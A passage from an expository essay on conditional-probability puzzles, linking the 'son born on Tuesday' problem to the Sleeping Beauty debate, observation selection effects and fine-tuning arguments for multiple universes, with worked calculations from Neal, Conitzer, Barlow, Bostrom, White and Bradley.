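Jack's mistake is to apply a calculation for a day fixed in advance to a father who will name whichever day is true. Khovanova also notes that in a week of *d* days his answer would be (2*d* − 1)/(4*d* − 1), so changing the length of the week would change the probability of a second son. That makes sense if fathers really are selected by a day chosen in advance, since a longer week makes each day a rarer trait. It is a problem for Jack, who thinks the answer would be the same even if he didn't hear the day.

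Khovanova has two children, including a son born on a Tuesday. In the comments on her blog post *A Son Born on Tuesday*, a reader argued that there was a 13/27 probability that her other child was also a boy, because she had started with a ready-made sentence and noticed that it was true of her. She asked him whether she was more likely to have started with another day and changed it to fit her son. He calculated that the probability would fall from 13/27 toward 1/3 as it became more certain that she would have made such a change.

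She also wonders why nobody argues about whether the other child was born on a Tuesday. That probability also depends on the procedure. Of the 27 combinations that pass the filter for a Tuesday son, three have both children born on a Tuesday, so the probability is 1/9. If the father picked a child at random and described that child, it is 1/7.

Downey agrees with critics of the event reading that the answer depends on how we get the information and that the puzzle leaves this out, but he still defends the reading. In his version, we must find the chance that a family's two children are both girls, given that at least one is a girl born on a Tuesday. He treats that information as a condition on families, which he considers standard practice. He says we need a model of the speaker to interpret a message, but some conditions aren't messages.

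Downey gives several reasons for making this the default. He believes the people who posed the puzzle intended it, and Bellos's account of Foshee supports him. It also fits the conventional meaning of conditional probability. The result seems paradoxical, and working out why it is true teaches people that one fact can be evidence for another without causing it. Some critics complain that the condition favors families with more girls, and Downey replies that this is how conditioning works.

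Downey also responds to an argument that symmetry forces the answer to be 1/2. According to this argument, if we don't know how a speaker chose what to say, we should treat boys and girls alike, and the days of the week alike. The reasoning about Gardner's informant then applies to a parent who could make any of 14 statements, from "a boy born on a Monday" to "a girl born on a Sunday".

Downey accepts this for messages but not for events. A family can have both a girl born on a Tuesday and a boy born on a Friday, so the 14 events overlap and their probabilities need not average to 1/2. He also finds it arbitrary to assume a symmetrical speaker when other assumptions could produce almost any answer. He argues that we can still answer an ambiguous question by adopting a conventional interpretation and stating it openly.

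This is a good defense of 13/27 as the answer to Downey's own question, which has no speaker. It is less convincing for Foshee's, because Foshee was talking about his own children, and a listener who took him literally might reasonably wonder why he brought up Tuesday. In his illustration with one girl and ten, Downey also picks a family and checks whether it has a girl born on a Tuesday, and that procedure would make 13/27 correct on the message reading as well.

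Khovanova and Downey agree on the calculations. She accepts 13/27 when someone asks a randomly chosen father whether he has a son born on a Tuesday, and he accepts 1/2 when a speaker chooses symmetrically among true statements. Both think the everyday wording doesn't specify the procedure. Downey uses a convention to choose one, but before giving a number, Khovanova wants to know why the father mentioned a son and a Tuesday.

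## Parallels with Sleeping Beauty and observation selection

The philosopher Adam Elga posed the Sleeping Beauty problem in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the whole plan but can't tell one waking from another. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? In *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, Winkler counts about 100 articles that have tried to answer this.

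Halfers, including the philosopher David Lewis, say the probability of heads is 1/2 when Beauty wakes. Lewis argued that she gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday and learns nothing relevant by waking, because she knew she would wake. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends this position and restates the argument using Bayes' theorem. Beauty is certain to wake whether the coin lands heads or tails, so waking doesn't change the odds.

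Thirders say that Beauty, on waking, should give heads a probability of 1/3. Barlow (2024) sets out Elga's argument for this in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, since the researchers could just as well wait until Monday afternoon to toss the coin. So a Monday after heads, a Monday after tails and a Tuesday after tails are equally likely, and the coin landed heads in one of the three. Counting wakings gives the same result, since 1,000 runs of the experiment produce about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails.

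### Conditioning on everything Beauty experiences

The statistician Radford Neal reaches almost the same answer as the thirders, using a calculation much like the one for the boy born on a Tuesday. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) argues that Beauty does learn something by waking. She might see a fly crawl up the wall or feel her heart beat at a certain rate. He wants her to condition on every such detail, however irrelevant it seems, but not on any claim about which day is "now". Her evidence is then that exactly these experiences occur at least once during the experiment. They have two chances to occur after tails but only one after heads.

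Suppose there are *n* equally likely streams of experience that she could have on any day, and that Monday's stream has no influence on Tuesday's. After heads, a particular stream occurs with probability 1/*n*. After tails, it fails to occur on either day with probability (1 − 1/*n*)², so it occurs at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)² = (1/*n*)(2 − 1/*n*). Heads and tails started out equally likely, so

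P(heads | this stream occurs at least once) = 1 / (1 + 2 − 1/*n*) = 1 / (3 − 1/*n*).

| Possible streams, *n* | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/5 |
| 8 | 8/23, about 0.348 |
| 1,000 | 1000/2999, about 0.333 |

The factor 2 − *p* from the Tuesday puzzle reappears here, with *p* = 1/*n*, because a tails run has two chances to include the stream, just as a family with two boys has two chances to include a Tuesday boy. But tails starts out as likely as heads, while two boys start out half as likely as one boy and one girl. As *p* gets smaller, the probability of heads therefore falls toward 1/3, whereas the probability of two boys in the Tuesday puzzle rises toward 1/2.

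The LessWrong user ksvanhorn worked through further cases in *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* (2018). If the researchers make sure that Monday and Tuesday differ, for instance by putting a white marble by the bed on one day and a black one on the other, Beauty's probability of heads is exactly 1/3, but it is 1/2 if they make the two days identical. If Beauty is a computer program whose only experience is a string of random binary digits, her probability of heads is 1/2 on waking, 2/5 after one digit and 4/11 after two.

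In this last case, Beauty knows before the digit arrives that either digit will lower her answer to 2/5, which seems suspicious. The arithmetic is consistent, because after tails she can see a 0 on one day and a 1 on the other, so the two events can both happen, just as a family can have two boys born on different weekdays. But she is in the same position as Khovanova's invented opponent Jack, who gave 13/27 whichever weekday the father named.

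### A man with two sons

A reply posted on LessWrong in June 2018 made the comparison with the Tuesday puzzle explicit. Its example is a man with two sons, at least one of whom was born on a Tuesday. The probability that both were born on the same day of the week is 1/13, because 13 of the 49 equally likely combinations of weekdays include a Tuesday, and in only one of those were both sons born on a Tuesday. If we instead ask a randomly chosen son which day he was born on and he says "Tuesday", the probability is 1/7, because we have learned nothing about his brother.

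According to the reply, Beauty's evidence resembles the son's answer. She notices what her current waking contains, and nobody has searched the experiment for a waking with those contents. If we treat her waking as a random draw from those in her run, a given stream of experience has probability 1/*n* after either heads or tails, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

The reply also describes a situation in which Neal's number would be correct. Suppose that Beauty sees three random binary digits at each waking, and resolves on Sunday to guess only if she sees 111. Among runs in which she guesses at least once, the probability of heads is 8/23. That probability is 4/11 if she resolves to guess when she sees either 000 or 001, and 1/2 if she resolves to guess whatever she sees. The experiment gives her no reason to resolve to do any of these.

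Commenters objected that even the 1/13 depends on an assumption about how we came to hear about Tuesday. It is right if someone undertook in advance to tell us whether at least one son was born on a Tuesday. Suppose instead that the speaker picks one son at random and reports his weekday. The speaker will always say "Tuesday" if both sons were born on a Tuesday, but only half the time for the 12 combinations with only one Tuesday, so the answer is 1/(1 + 6) = 1/7. This is the message reading again, and the reply's author accepted it.

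Their agreement about the sons doesn't settle the question about Beauty. Every man in the example has two sons, so we get 1/7 whether we pick a man and then one of his sons, or pick from all the sons of all such men. But Beauty's runs contain either one waking or two. Half our picks come from heads runs if we pick a run and then a waking within it, but only a third do if we pick from all the wakings in many runs. A thirder can therefore agree that Beauty's evidence resembles a random draw and still answer 1/3.

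### Why knowing the procedure doesn't settle it

In the two-child puzzle, people who agree on the reporting procedure agree on the answer. Beauty knows the whole experimental procedure, yet halfers and thirders still disagree, because the procedure doesn't determine whether she should treat her waking as a random draw, or what it would be drawn from.

In *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, Conitzer (2015) devised a version of Sleeping Beauty with the same structure as the two-child puzzle, though he doesn't mention that puzzle. The researchers toss two fair coins, then wake Beauty on Monday to show her one and on Tuesday to show her the other. She can't tell which is which. If she wakes and sees heads, how likely is it that the coins match?

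Some halfers discard the outcomes that the evidence excludes and keep the relative odds of the rest. When Beauty sees heads, this removes only the case of two tails and gives 1/3, as in the event reading of the Mr. Smith puzzle. Conitzer considers this answer untenable because Beauty would also say 1/3 on seeing tails. She would therefore know on Sunday that she was going to say 1/3, although the right answer on Sunday is 1/2. The same symmetry argument ruled out 1/3 for Gardner's informant.

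Conitzer suggests that halfers could instead treat the waking as a random draw from those in Beauty's own run. This method works like the random-child procedure and gives 1/2. He then changes the experiment so that the researchers wake her only on days when that day's coin landed heads. A run with one head and one tail now always includes a heads waking, just as a mixed family always passes Gardner's filter, so this method gives 1/3. Thirders, who count all heads wakings equally, get 1/2 in both versions.

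| Method | Coins match, always woken | Coins match, woken only on heads | Heads in the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike out excluded outcomes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Draw from the wakings in one run | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Count all wakings equally | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Drawing a waking from one run and counting all wakings give the same answer when every run has two wakings, just as every family has two children. The two methods give different answers when the coins determine how many wakings there are.

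Neal tries to settle the matter by adding a Prince, whom the researchers wake on both days regardless of the coin toss and who also forgets Monday. When the Prince wakes, he sees that Beauty is awake too. This was certain if the coin landed tails and had probability 1/2 if it landed heads, so he gives heads a probability of 1/3. Beauty has the same information as the Prince, and Neal sees no reason for her to disagree with him. This is a serious difficulty for halfers. Conitzer reports that one of them, John Pittard, accepts in a similar case that two people who share all their information can rationally reach different answers.

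Neal also offers a version without memory loss. A sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If it lands tails, he will have one child with each of two women in different ports. If it lands heads, he will have a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child and know all this, but you don't know which city comes first. The probability that you are his only child is 1/3, because your birth was certain after tails and had probability 1/2 after heads. But a halfer can reply that you might never have been born, whereas Beauty was certain to wake. In the comments on *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, ksvanhorn notes that to match the sailor's case, a second coin would have to choose Beauty's day after heads, and her two days after tails would have to differ.

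### Are the wakings exclusive?

*The Solution to Sleeping Beauty* (2024), a LessWrong post defending 1/2, rejects the thirders' division into three cases because the Monday and Tuesday wakings after tails both happen in the same run. They aren't mutually exclusive, so we can't divide a total probability of 1 among the three cases. Averaging the answers for the seven weekdays failed for the same reason, because one family could appear on two lists. In the post's simulated records of the experiment, a Tuesday waking always follows a Monday waking after tails, but a simulated list of wakings drawn at random has no such order. The post's model has two outcomes, one waking after heads and two after tails, and gives heads a probability of 1/2.

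Thirders can answer that for Beauty it can't be both Monday and Tuesday now. Barlow makes this precise with pairs, each made up of a coin result and a day. Beauty is in only one pair at a time, so the pairs exclude one another and ordinary probability theory applies to them, but it doesn't determine their probabilities. If Beauty treats the two days after tails alike, and agrees with an outside observer once they have shared all their information, each of the three pairs gets 1/3. If she instead keeps heads at its Sunday probability of 1/2, the two days after tails get 1/4 each.

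Under the halfer weights, if Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out the tails-and-Tuesday case, which had probability 1/4, and her probability of heads rises to 2/3, even if the researchers haven't yet tossed the coin. Lewis accepted this awkward result. Double halfers keep the probability of heads at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, but Barlow objects that they must redefine conditional probability to do so.

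Betting doesn't settle the dispute either. Neal imagines offering Beauty a bet at each waking that wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. Accepting gains her $4 after tails and costs her $3 after heads, so she should accept, although it seems she should refuse if she gives heads a probability of 1/2. But this bet is settled at every waking. If the researchers settled only one bet per run, the fair odds would be even. Choosing between these bets raises the same question as choosing whether to count wakings or runs.

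In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz traces the disagreement to whether rationality constrains how beliefs change over time. If it does, he thinks 1/2 is the most plausible answer, and if it doesn't, 1/3. In *Sleeping Beauty and Tuesdays*, Khovanova (2022) considers the problem mathematically resolved and wants Wikipedia to stop describing an ongoing debate. That is hard to reconcile with recent defenses of both answers, which mostly use the same arithmetic but differ on what it should represent.

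### Observation selection effects

Thirders count wakings, so they give more weight to runs of the experiment in which Beauty has more chances to observe anything. This connects her problem to observation selection effects, which are biases in evidence that arise because only some cases could have been observed, or observed by us. Neal's example is a telephone poll, which leaves out the opinions of people without telephones.

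Neal works through a case in which the observer is part of the sample. Researchers recruit between 1 and 20 people, with every number equally likely, and each person tosses a coin three times in a separate room. You are one of them, and you get heads, tails, tails. The problem is to find the probability that there are 20 subjects.

Suppose you condition only on at least one subject having got this sequence. The probability of that is 1/8 with one subject and about 93% with 20, or 7.4 times as high. The chance that there are 20 subjects rises from 5% to 6.9%. Neal calls this reasoning invalid, because you had to get some sequence, and it shouldn't matter which. The same mistake occurs when a father who would have named any weekday is treated as if he had been selected for having a boy born on a Tuesday.

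The selection effect comes from recruitment. If the researchers chose from a pool of 100 people, your chance of taking part was 1% with one subject and 20% with 20. Being recruited is therefore 20 times as likely in the larger experiment, and the chance that there are 20 subjects rises to 9.5%. Your coin tosses don't change this, because you had a 1/8 chance of that sequence however many subjects there were. Conditioning on every detail about yourself gives almost the same answer. Two subjects are very unlikely to match in every detail, so the chance that at least one of 20 subjects fits your description is almost 20 times the chance that a single subject does.

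It is less clear whether existing is like being recruited. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption, we reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some class. Applied to Beauty's wakings, this gives the halfer answer. Adding the Self-Indication Assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence that there are many observers, gives the thirder answer. But suppose two theories are otherwise equally plausible, and one implies ten intelligent species while the other implies ten trillion. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, we should favor the second by a trillion to one before anyone takes a measurement, and Bostrom rejects the assumption for this reason.

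### Fine-tuning and many universes

The Standard Model has about 19 free parameters, and only a small range of their values appears to allow complex chemistry. Some philosophers and scientists take this apparent fine-tuning as evidence that there are many universes, since at least one of many would probably permit life. *Fine-tuning and multiple universes* (White, 2000) argues that this inference is a mistake, because the existence of other universes doesn't make it any more likely that this one permits life. On this view, the inference is like that of a gambler who sees a double six and concludes that there have probably been many earlier rolls.

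Suppose, for example, that there is either one universe or two, with even odds, and that each independently permits life with probability 1/10. If the evidence is that a universe picked out in advance permits life, its probability is 1/10 either way, so the odds don't change. If the evidence is that at least one universe permits life, its probability is 1/10 with one universe and 19/100 with two. This evidence is 1.9 times as likely with two universes, which is again 2 − *p*, with *p* = 1/10, so the chance of two universes rises from 1/2 to 19/29, or about 0.66.

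Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, replies that the argument doesn't commit the gambler's mistake. He says the key issue is how the universe we observe is selected, and that accounting for this preserves the support for many universes. In the small example, a procedure that picked a universe at random and then checked it for life would leave the odds even. A procedure that could only lead to a universe with life, and would find one if it existed, would give 19/29.

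White's and Bradley's arguments don't depend on the two-child puzzle, and the usual comparison in their debate is with gamblers. Their disagreement still resembles the one over Mr. Smith, where the answer depends on whether someone looked for a boy or happened to describe one. But while we can ask Mr. Smith why he mentioned a boy, we can't examine a procedure that assigned us to a universe. A supporter of White can say that if this universe had been lifeless, we wouldn't have turned up in another one, while a supporter of Bradley can say that nobody could ever have observed a lifeless universe from inside it. Shafer's requirement of a protocol is especially hard to meet here, because we could never have learned that our universe was lifeless.

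In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom accepts part of the case for many universes. He argues that fine-tuning favors theories on which at least one universe probably contains observers, but gives no reason to prefer still more universes once that is probable. The argument also requires that nobody would exist to observe the constants if they had other values. If observers could exist whatever value a constant took, and we measured a rare one, having many universes would make it likely that somebody measured that value. But many other observers would probably measure different values, so our own measurement would be about as surprising as with a single universe.
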